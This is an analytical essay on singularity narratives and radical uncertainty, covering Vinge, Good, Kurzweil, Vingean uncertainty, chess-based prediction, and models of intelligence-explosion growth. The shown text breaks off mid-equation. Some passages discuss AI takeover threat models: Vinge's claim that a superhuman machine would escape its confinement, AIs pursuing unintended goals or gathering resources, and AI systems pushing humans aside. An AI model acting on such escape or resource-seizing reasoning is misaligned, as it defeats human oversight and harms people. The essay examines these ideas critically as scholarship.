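# Singularity stories and decisions under radical uncertainty

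## What a singularity story is, and the kinds of uncertainty it raises

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for existing models to describe. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea in the early 1980s, and SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity* traces the word in print to his January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine. The term has since been used more loosely. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe an event or phase that will radically change human civilization, with possible causes that include genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as artificial intelligence.

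A singularity story is a narrative, whether fiction or forecast, of how such an event comes about or what follows it. These stories matter beyond literature because people have to act on them. A legislature that writes rules for AI systems, or a student who picks a profession that takes ten years to learn, relies on some picture of the coming decades. Vinge denied that anyone could have one. He told *Wired* in 1995 that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point", in an interview included in Elon University's collection of predictions. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* agrees that nobody can now say what a superintelligent AI would think of or intend, but it also urges people to act quickly before one emerges, because afterwards it will probably be too late. Transpolitica sees no contradiction here, since one can expect profound changes without knowing what they will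 be. That seems right, but it gives the legislature and the student very little guidance.

### Three claims that share a word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). The function 1/*x* does this as *x* approaches zero. The borrowed word has misled people. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature. Only one of them involves progress becoming infinite in a finite time, and he wrote that few people, if any, find it plausible. Most of the others fall into three groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a horizon past which prediction fails.

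The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technological change accelerates because each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next. He estimates that the pace of change doubles about every ten years, so that 25 calendar years will bring a century of progress at the speed of 2001, and the whole twenty-first century about 20,000 years of it. Both figures follow if the first decade runs at twice the 2001 speed and each later decade at twice the speed of the one before. The first two decades then yield 20 and 40 years of progress, and the next five years another 40, for a total of 100. All ten decades yield 20,460. Kurzweil's unit of progress is the "paradigm shift", a fundamental change of method, and it is unclear whether anyone can count those. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything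 a human being can, and that by 2045 merging with machines will have increased effective human intelligence a billionfold.

The idea of an intelligence explosion rests on an argument about machine design, not on a historical curve. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Good observed that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, includes a condition that shorter quotations of this remark leave out, which is that the machine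 must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

In 1983, Vinge compared the arrival of intelligences greater than the human kind to the centre of a black hole, past which the world goes beyond human understanding. Ten years later he called it a point where "our old models must be discarded", because from then on the new ideas would come from minds unlike ours. He distinguished this from an earlier remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of an "essential singularity" in history that ever-accelerating progress seemed to be approaching. In a 2001 interview quoted by SF Dictionary, Vinge said von Neumann thought technological progress itself would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, while he saw the fundamental cause as technology creating something smarter than people.

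Writers often hold several of these claims at once. Vinge held all three in 1993, and Good expected his explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, tried to separate them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims are modest and support one another: technological change drives further technological change, minds better than ours would make the world very strange, and better minds could build still better ones.

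The strong versions of the three singularity claims conflict with one another. According to the strong version of accelerating change, technology follows such smooth curves that we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's strong claim is that nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as smart, so the future is absolutely unpredictable once such minds exist. In the strong version of the intelligence explosion, each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. A forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 is predicting what Vinge says no human can predict. She is also assuming that smarter minds won't change the speed of progress, which conflicts with the intelligence explosion.

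That forecaster accepts accelerating change but neither of the other two ideas. Kurzweil comes close to this position. He rejects the idea that people cannot see past the "event horizon", because he thinks humans can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards, but he does expect machines to improve themselves.

The draft book chapter *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* names all three senses of "singularity" but is only about the intelligence explosion. A reader could go further and expect an explosion without believing in accelerating history or a limit on prediction. They could believe that technology has advanced slowly and steadily for decades, that one breakthrough in AI research will start the loop of self-improvement, and that the resulting machine will predictably pursue whatever goal its builders gave it.

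The 1983 passage is a nearly pure example of the limit alone. It describes a mind greater than ours, with no feedback loop and no accelerating curve. Sandberg sketches how such a mind could arrive without acceleration. Machine ability rises in a straight line from a very low start, human ability stays the same, and machine ability eventually passes it.

### Story, scenario and forecast

People who argue about the singularity also mix up three kinds of statement. An easy way to tell them apart is to ask what would make each one wrong. Vinge's 1993 essay contains all three.

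Vinge writes of the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". This is close to a forecast, which states how probable an outcome is, precisely enough for somebody to check later. It gives a range of dates but no probability, since "surprised" could mean that he gave the years outside that range one chance in five or one in a hundred. Good did slightly better when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century, which sets a deadline and a probability above one half. Even then, one miss cannot refute a forecast of 60 per cent, because the forecast allows a four in ten chance that the event won't happen. A critic can instead collect many forecasts at 60 per cent and see whether about 60 in every hundred came true. The outcome also has to be clear. Kurzweil's 2029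 is a definite year, but two honest judges could look at the same machine that year and disagree about whether it does "everything" a human being can do.

Elsewhere in the essay Vinge asks what the world would look like if the singularity never came. Single neurons might turn out to compute far more than most researchers suppose, so that the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off early in the new century, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have splendid machines but no way to improve them, a golden age that was also an end of progress. This is a scenario, a description of one possible future that people use to think or plan with, and it need not carry a probability. Vinge plainly did not expect it, but he apparently returned to the idea.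 *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of works, records a 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" A scenario fails if its parts contradict one another, if it could not happen, or if it omits what its users needed to think about, but not merely because events took another course.

Vinge imagines researchers caught off guard when their machine awakens. One protests that all the previous models were catatonic and that the team was only adjusting some parameters. This is a fragment of a story, in which one event leads to another. Readers do not call a story false because its events did not happen, but they can object that one event would not lead to the next. They might argue that the laboratory would have noticed sooner, or that a machine could not test its new design as fast as the plot requires. If the teller adds "and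 this is roughly what will happen by 2030", the story also becomes a forecast, and has to be accurate as well as plausible.

When people confuse scenarios with predictions, an author can present a dated prediction and, after the date passes, claim it was only a scenario. Critics can also dismiss a useful scenario because it did not come true, even though it was never offered as a prediction.

### From risk to unawareness

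How much a forecast can offer depends on what people don't know, and economists have argued about that for a century. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty. He borrowed the example of a champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. If a steady share of them bursts every year, the maker treats the loss as an ordinary expense, like the cost of corks. But a decision to enter a new line of business is too unlike other decisions for anyone to group them and count how often they succeed, and Knight called this uncertainty proper.

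Under risk, the decision maker knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Roulette is the standard example. A European wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on a single number pays 35 to 1. The gambler can calculate her average result before the wheel turns: 35 × 1/37 − 1 × 36/37 = −1/37, a loss of about 2.7 per cent of the stake. She does not know where the ball will land, but studying the future further would not improve her decision.

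People know much less about a new drug. Suppose 300 patients have taken it and none has suffered liver damage. The true rate of damage could still be as high as about one in a hundred, by the usual 95 per cent limit. One pharmacologist is reassured by the safety of chemically similar drugs, while another thinks this drug works by a different route and that the comparison is worthless. Patients disagree about whether two more months of life are worth constant nausea. Robert Lempert of the research organisation RAND, with Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, gave the usual definition of this condition, called deep uncertainty, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects actions with results, the probabilities to put into it, and the value of the outcomes.

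John Maynard Keynes, in his article "The General Theory of Employment" (1937), contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Of uncertainties like the war and the copper price, he wrote, "we simply do not know." He did not pursue a difference between these two examples. Someone worried about copper at least knows that the answer will be a price. A planner worried about a war in thirty years can write down "war" and "no war", but she also needs to know who will fight, over what and with which weapons. She faces radical uncertainty in the strict sense, which means that people cannot list all the possible outcomes and so cannot give a full set of probabilities.

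Economists used the phrase long before John Kay and Mervyn King popularized it with their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), which makes a simpler distinction between resolvable and radical uncertainty. They call uncertainty resolvable if we can remove it by looking something up, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, or represent it with known probabilities, as in roulette. They call all other uncertainty radical, which includes uncertainty about the copper price and much of the uncertainty about the drug, as well as uncertainty about the war.

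The planner at least knows that her list has gaps. A shopkeeper in 1900 who wondered how people would buy goods a century later might have considered more department stores, more mail-order catalogues and orders by telephone. The internet had not occurred to him, so he could not give it a probability. If he had divided 100 per cent among the three possibilities on his list, he would have left nothing for the internet, even though he had never judged it unlikely or impossible. Decision theorists use the term unawareness for not having thought of a possibility. Weighing the options on his list more carefully would not have helped him.

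The three senses of "singularity" involve different kinds of uncertainty. If Kurzweil's curves were as smooth as the strong version of his claim requires, a planner could treat the arrival of AI almost as a risk, with a date and a margin of error. An intelligence explosion puts the planner in the doctors' position, because experts disagree about the model itself, specifically how much each improvement would help with the next. They may also disagree about how good the outcome would be, since in Vinge's most hopeful version humans become their own successors, which not everyone would welcome. And if Vinge is right about the limit on what people can foresee, the list of possible outcomes leaves out the most important ones, which nobody now alive could identify.

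A singularity story may describe an event that no human author can imagine, which raises the question of whether it can be credible at all. A second question is how people can plan if they give up on prediction. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) regards the pursuit of predictions as counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change, and aims at better decisions instead. It is far from obvious whether that advice applies to a future with superhuman machines. Research on how well people forecast, and how far ahead their skill lasts, raises a third question about what forecasting can add for someone who has to decide before the outcome is known.

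## Can anyone describe a world shaped by superhuman intelligence?

Vinge first met the problem as a young writer. In 1966, *Analog* magazine published his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with a computer link that makes it far more intelligent. Vinge never wrote the natural sequel, about the first human with the same advantage. He once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell sent it back with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge wrote that he had extended a technology in a straightforward way and was "precipitated over an abyss". His account of the episode opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI reference site Arbital.

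He later turned this difficulty into a general claim about the future. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What happens after a singularity depends on choices made by minds smarter than ours.
2. To predict a choice, people must be able to work it out for themselves.
3. People cannot work out the choices of a mind smarter than their own.
4. So nobody can describe what happens after a singularity, and no story set there is credible.

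Vinge's evidence in 1993 came from other science fiction writers. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, so he expected them to notice the problem first. They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near term, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". He had also heard comic-book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could do everything.

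This is fairly weak evidence about the future itself, because writers who feel that enormous change is close may be wrong, as G. Harry Stine's career suggests. He published an essay called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" in 1961 and another in 1985 saying that it was still too conservative. In *Terrible Angels*, a survey of singularity fiction, Broderick (2012) reports asking Stine for his view in 1996. Stine answered that science fiction was *still* too conservative, but did not mention his own earlier projections, which Broderick calls wildly optimistic.

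Novelists also need more detail than most people who think about the future. A novelist with a superhuman character has to write its plans and conversation line by line. A government may only need to know whether such a mind would end up in control, and someone could know that without being able to write its dialogue.

### The result and the moves

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to have proved that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its final goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the short proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions, so she would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so she cannot predict its decisions.

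At most, this argument rules out predicting every decision. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being able to play like one. *On Controllability of AI* concedes that people may still predict better than random guessing, and claims only that there is some limit on how much better.

Vinge's argument is also about events, and people can often predict an event without predicting the choices that lead to it. Chess players have ratings under the Elo system, which turns the difference between two ratings, *d*, into the score that the stronger player should expect per game:

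expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two equal players have *d* = 0 and expect 0.5 each. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player expects 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, the stronger player expects 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so a spectator who barely knows the rules can predict that this player will score about 99 points in 100 games. But even if the spectator could guess each of the stronger player's moves half the time, her chance of guessing all of them correctly in a 40-move game would be one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion.

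She is confident about the result because the gap in skill is large. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the score was only 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. That average of 0.58 points per game corresponds to a gap of about 58 Elo points. Six games are a small sample, but somebody who knew Deep Blue was better by that margin would have been only slightly more confident about any single game than about a coin toss. The chess example applies to singularity stories because they usually assume that the machine is far ahead.

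Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the state of mind in which someone considering a much more capable agent becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue. Before every turn, you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. You have the same beliefs about both players' next moves, yet you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly.

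The difference is clearest after a surprise. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought very unlikely, you conclude that it saw something you missed and that your position is worse than you thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that it picked a bad move by chance, and you expect to win sooner. Because you know that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win, you can predict something about how the game will end that your guesses about single moves leave out. People have this gap in their beliefs because they can't work out the whole game from each position, as a perfect reasoner could.

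The claim that people cannot predict a smarter mind's exact moves has limits too. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, for example, no machine can beat a careful adult. A reader's comment below the article adds that someone could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and predict its moves exactly. The commenter admits that this would take impossibly long, but the obstacle in this case is only time.

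Vinge distinguished a mind that only thinks faster than ours, which he called weak superhumanity, from one that thinks better. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's experience. If the machine is only faster, people could eventually retrace its reasoning and understand the future it creates, but no amount of time would be enough if its mind exceeds ours as ours exceeds a dog's.

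Vinge also predicted an outcome without predicting the steps leading to it when he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly, so that one minute for the guards is nearly two years for the prisoner. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out, but he did not say how. If that reasoning is sound, predicting events does not always require working out the choices behind them.

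### What chess supplies and the world may not

The spectator at the chess match knows what the players want. Otherwise she could not say who would win, because a brilliant player might be trying to lose. She also knows which moves the rules allow, which is easy to overlook. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

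In the real world, unlike in a game, nobody has a list of the possible moves. A superhuman machine might use chemistry that no chemist has discovered, or a weakness in human institutions that nobody has noticed. This is another case of unawareness, and *Re: The Singularity*, an email from a discussion of Vinge's ideas, treats it as the central problem. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998, but some future possibilities could still be imagined. Benjamin Franklin, for example, had already thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead for later revival. According to the email, Vinge worries that people will be unable to imagine the possibilities at all.

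Not knowing which moves an agent will make weakens a prediction about the result less than one might expect. If the agent has a definite goal, having options that nobody else has thought of makes it more likely to succeed. But those options also make it harder to predict what obstacles it faces, or what will happen to everything outside that goal.

Not knowing a superintelligence's goal is a more serious problem. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which the economist Robin Hanson organized in 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the goal need not be unknown, because people will build the first superintelligence and can influence what it values. Unless they make a serious mistake, he argued, it will have their values and keep them. A forecaster could then list the values that the builders are likely to hold and expect the world to settle into a state that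 satisfies one of them.

Bostrom saw that even knowing a machine's goal might not tell anyone what the future looks like. People could be certain that a machine's goal was the greatest possible amount of pleasure in the universe and still have no idea which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, or what living in that universe would be like. The builders may also make a serious mistake and give the machine the wrong goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. *Why did you pick this setup?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one possible future in which AI systems often pursue ends that are not quite what anybody intended. People living through that future would know that the AI systems are very capable, but not what they are trying to achieve.

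The chess example supports a conditional prediction. If the machine is pursuing a certain outcome, and that outcome is possible, people should expect it to happen. This is more than Vinge's argument allows, but much less than the chess spectator can predict.

### Predictions that do not depend on the goal

Some predictions about a superhuman intelligence might hold even if nobody knows its goals, including some based on the laws of physics. If nothing can travel faster than light, a superhuman mind can't either. Chaos also limits what any mind can foresee. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After twelve bounces it has grown about 244 million times (5^12), so an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. No intelligence can forecast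 the ball's path beyond that point, because nobody can measure its position more finely than the width of an atom.

Hanson thought that economics and evolution also gave grounds for some predictions. If many superhuman agents compete for energy, those that use it efficiently will outcompete those that waste it, whatever else goes on in their minds. In the email discussion that followed the published comments, Finney (1998) defended this kind of reasoning, writing that people may be like ants beside such minds, but that ants successfully predict some aspects of human behaviour.

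Limits of this sort rule out many futures but still allow very different ones. The speed of light limits how fast a machine civilization could spread through space, but it doesn't determine whether the civilization would want to. Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would send out a wave of colonization at a substantial fraction of that speed. Vinge, in his 1995 *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary*, suggested that the singularity might explain why we see no sign of other intelligent life. Both futures are compatible with the same physics. A machine can also get around some limits. If it cannot predict a pinball's path, for example, it may still be able to pick up the ball. The economic argument depends on there being many competitors, because a single agent without rivals could be as wasteful as it liked. Bostrom suspected that there might not be many.

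Hanson also attacked the comparison Vinge relied on most, often saying that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as a goldfish understands people. Hanson answered that a goldfish fails to understand us because it cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and have a general theory of minds and computation that they can apply to very different minds. This seems a good reply to the comparison, but people could understand in general how a mind works and still be unable to predict what it will do next. In economics, Hanson's own field, researchers have a decent account of how markets work but cannot say what share prices will do tomorrow.

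In answer to the comments, Vinge weakened his claim, saying only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (Lorrey, 1998) quotes a message in which Hanson complained that this seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. The weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it no longer rules out stories about what comes afterwards. Vinge admitted that he liked to speculate about that himself, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

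Vinge still held the stronger claim. In a 2008 interview, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he placed himself more firmly than most people on the side of the event horizon. He also recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had objected in 1982 that the transition would look smooth and clear to him, because he intended to "ride that curve" and become more intelligent along with the machines. Vinge granted that this might make his own point moot if the change took years. Moravec's objection is little help to anyone who has to judge a singularity story now, without enhanced intelligence.

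Another approach is to predict the means that agents with very different goals would share, an idea AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Arbital gives the example of a huge, well-designed alien machine of unknown purpose. Someone who saw superconducting cables in it could guess that they carried electrical power efficiently from one place to another, without knowing what the aliens wanted the power for. Similarly, almost any large project needs energy and materials, so we may be more confident that a superhuman agent will gather resources than we are of any claim about its final goal.

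The prediction fails for an agent with a small goal, such as finishing one calculation and then switching itself off. It also assumes that people would recognise the means an agent uses. Cables and pipes are human inventions, and a superhuman agent might use something people could not identify, just as a dog in a power station does not know that the machines generate electricity. Even when the prediction holds, it describes only how an agent would pursue its goals, and not what the world would be used for once it had achieved them.

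### When all paths lead to the same place

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on another argument. They say nobody can predict the details of the future, just as nobody can predict the weather a month from now, but people can predict the endpoint if almost every path leads to it. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they sketch several other ways their story of ruin could have begun, all ending in the same disaster. In one, researchers find a breakthrough in how machines learn. In another, progress stalls for years before somebody discovers a better algorithm. In a third, there is never a breakthrough, and AI spreads gradually through the economy until AI systems acting together could push people aside.

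The form of the argument is sound. Nobody needs to calculate a marble's path to know that it will come to rest at the bottom of a bowl, but people know this because they can see the bowl's shape. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more persuasive than the one they had room to tell.

A hundred stories would not settle the matter either. If 95 of them ended in ruin and had a probability of 0.5 per cent each, while the other five ended well and had a probability of 10.5 per cent each, the probability of ruin would be 47.5 per cent. Counting the bad endings therefore doesn't show how likely ruin is without the probability of each story. Builders who want to survive will also try to make the good endings more likely. The collection would still contain only stories that somebody had thought of, and Vinge's argument relies on that weakness.

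Yudkowsky and Soares say their case rests on the general arguments in their book, not on counting. They invite unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align with human wishes, or unrealistically powerless. This challenge is useful because it shows where the disagreement lies. Someone who thinks builders can reliably give a machine the goals they want won't find the optimistic story unrealistic.

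### Ruin and paradise on the same footing

If nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, then nobody can know that it will be terrible. The prediction that superhuman machines will kill everyone and the prediction that they will cure every disease are both about that world, so anyone who uses Vinge's argument to dismiss one has to give up the other as well.

Vinge called the world after superhuman intelligence unknowable, yet he made substantial claims about it in his 1993 essay. He named human extinction and immortality as possible results, which he could defend as a mere list of possibilities. But he also wrote that the new world *will* have networks of extremely high capacity, and that the ability to communicate across them will be a central feature of strongly superhuman minds. He expected that pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and concluded that the new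 era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which rests on the idea of separate and unchanging minds.

Bostrom went further in 1998, arguing that if we can't know anything about a world shaped by superhuman intelligence, we have no reason to try to steer towards a good version of it, because we can't tell how our actions now will affect it. Such ignorance would also undercut Transpolitica's advice to act before a superintelligence emerges. Vinge seems to have accepted some of this. He told Hanson that if the transition is slow, speculation about superhuman minds is a matter of life and death.

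The objection does not make ruin and paradise equally likely, because complete ignorance is no basis for assigning probabilities. Someone who splits her belief evenly between "ruin" and "paradise" gives ruin one chance in two. If she adds "something that is neither" and splits evenly again, she gives it one in three, although she has learned nothing new about machines. So a person who dismisses a confident story of disaster on these grounds cannot also conclude from them that the danger is small.

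People who expect ruin can answer the objection by arguing that some things about a world with superhuman intelligence are predictable. They can say that a powerful agent would gather resources whatever its goals, and that nearly all paths from there are bad for humanity. Optimists can reason in the same way. In Bostrom's 1998 argument, many paths also lead to one outcome, a world that the builders would have chosen. The two sides disagree about which goals the machines will have, and Vinge's argument doesn't support either side on that question.

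*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* approaches the same problem through the philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between technological prediction and prophecy. A technological prediction is about what will happen if people take certain steps, while a prophecy is about what will happen whatever they do. The article places speculation about the singularity on the border between the two. "If the builders fail to control its goals, the machine will take resources that people need" is on the technological side. "The end of the human era is coming" is a prophecy, and Vinge's argument is a much stronger objection to it than to the technological prediction.

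### How novelists get round the problem

Science fiction writers kept writing past Vinge's wall, though some of them resented it. *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl*, a book chapter on these writers, quotes the British novelist Charles Stross's coarse complaint that Vinge had fouled the punchbowl they all had to drink from. Broderick wrote that if Vinge was right, writers would have no pattern of reasonable expectation to follow, only "opacity". His survey still summarises many imagined singularities.

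The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* (2023) lists several ways of writing about the singularity without showing a superhuman mind from within. Some authors stop before it happens, as David Marusek does in his novels beginning with *Counting Heads* (2005), which show a society strained by its approach. Others keep the superhuman mind offstage and tell the story through someone the change has left behind.

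Vinge combined these methods in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). His characters spend the crucial period inside stasis fields, which The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) compares to time capsules. When they come out, everyone else is gone. The novel implies that humanity passed through a singularity, but neither the characters nor the reader sees it. This lets Vinge show an empty Earth without inventing the reasoning of the people who left.

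Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) comes closer. Machines rebuild the Solar System into a vast computer around the Sun. The characters copy their minds into software and come back from the dead, but they remain recognisably human and watch the largest changes from outside. Popular Science's *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* describes a scene in which three crew members on a voyage to meet an alien civilization sit in a copy of an old Amsterdam pub, where a journalist asks whether they believe in the singularity. The scene is easy to follow because none of the characters in it is much more intelligent than the reader.

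The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* also discusses an anthology of singularity fiction, and finds that surprisingly few of its stories convey how alien a world shaped by superhuman intelligence would be. The one it names without hesitation is Stross's "Nightfall", which became part of *Accelerando*.

An author can also set a limit on intelligence within the story. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), society banned thinking machines after a revolt, so the plot can center on human rulers and their schemes. Vinge made the limit a law of nature. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), how far minds and machines can develop depends on where in the galaxy they are. Civilizations in the "Slow Zone" progress for a few hundred years and then reach a ceiling, while superhuman Powers exist only in the outermost region. Vinge said he built this universe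 to try out different possibilities, and it let him use the galactic empires he thought science fiction had lost.

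## The growth claim behind the stories

In Vinge's Slow Zone, a law of nature limits how intelligent minds can become. Most singularity stories instead require each gain in machine intelligence to make the next gain larger or bring it sooner. Otherwise, people might still build machines smarter than themselves, but they would have years or decades to get used to each one.

Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable, though he went from a machine that can design better machines to an explosion in a single step. A fuller version of the argument has four premises:

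1. People will build a machine that is better than any human at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine can design a better one than people could.
3. Every increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.
4. The rounds of redesign follow one another quickly, and nothing stops them for a long time.

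If all four are true, machine intelligence will soon be far beyond ours.

The philosopher David Chalmers added the claim about proportionate increases in 2010, and most of the dispute is about it. Without such increases, a machine could improve itself in every round and still not produce an intelligence explosion. If each redesign makes a machine 10 per cent more intelligent, fifty rounds multiply its intelligence by 117. But if each round's percentage is only nine-tenths of the one before (10, 9, 8.1 and so on), its intelligence never reaches even 2.7 times the starting level.

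Chalmers defended the claim briefly, writing that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that this is one observation from the dawn of computing, when easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also shifts from intelligence to design ability, although plenty of very intelligent people in Turing's day could not have designed a computer. Thorstad seems right that a single case is weak support for a claim about what is always true.

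### One equation, three outcomes

The simplest model replaces the separate rounds with continuous growth:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here *I* is machine intelligence, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the starting pace. The exponent *p* sets how strongly present intelligence helps produce more. With *I* = 1 at the start and *k* = 0.5 a year, the solutions are (1 + *t*/4)² for *p* = 0.5, e^(*t*/2) for *p* = 1, and 1/(1 − *t*/4)² for *p* = 1.5.

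| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

When *p* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as intelligence rises. When *p* is 1, the rate stays constant, and when *p* is above 1, it keeps rising. The argument about an intelligence explosion is almost entirely about *p*, or what Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. After a year, the highest of the three curves is only 14 per cent above the lowest, so someone with a rough measure of intelligence might not be able to tell which curve she was on.

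One can accept the growth claim without believing that growth will become infinite. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) compares the infinity to the singularities physicists find in their models, which mark where a model must break down and something it leaves out must take over. World population is a good example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 paper fitted a curve that went to infinity in 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations' 2019 projection had it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

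Forethought also finds that the equation doesn't show how long each round takes. If every round takes six months, four years contain eight rounds, and eight finite gains make a finite total. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero length. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. But a real laboratory has to train each model and run experiments on it, which takes some minimum time. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. For instance, if *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I* × log *I*, it rises as an exponential of an exponential and is finite on every date.

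A singularity story doesn't need infinite growth either. If the growth in the last column stopped permanently at 3.9 years, the machine would still be 1,600 times as intelligent as when it started. Advocates usually have an increase of about this size in mind. Thorstad quotes two who require a machine two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, and Chalmers imagined one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

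The jump also has to be fast, and exponential growth can be slow. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account earning 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but does not make anyone rich quickly. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which would give governments time to legislate.

### Reasons to expect the growth to slow

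Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may reach roughly human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. His first objection is that ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by putting more people and money into research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that the problems themselves are hard, so replacing human researchers with machines will not remove the difficulty.

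That history counts against Bostrom's case for an explosion in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom modeled the rate of AI improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of improving AI. He assumed that effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty is inversely proportional to it, which makes *p* equal to 2. His evidence for falling difficulty was that the capacity of computers had doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, but the effort was far from constant.

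Defenders reply that an explosion can happen even if ideas do get harder to find. Forethought sets out how, using a standard equation from growth economics. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

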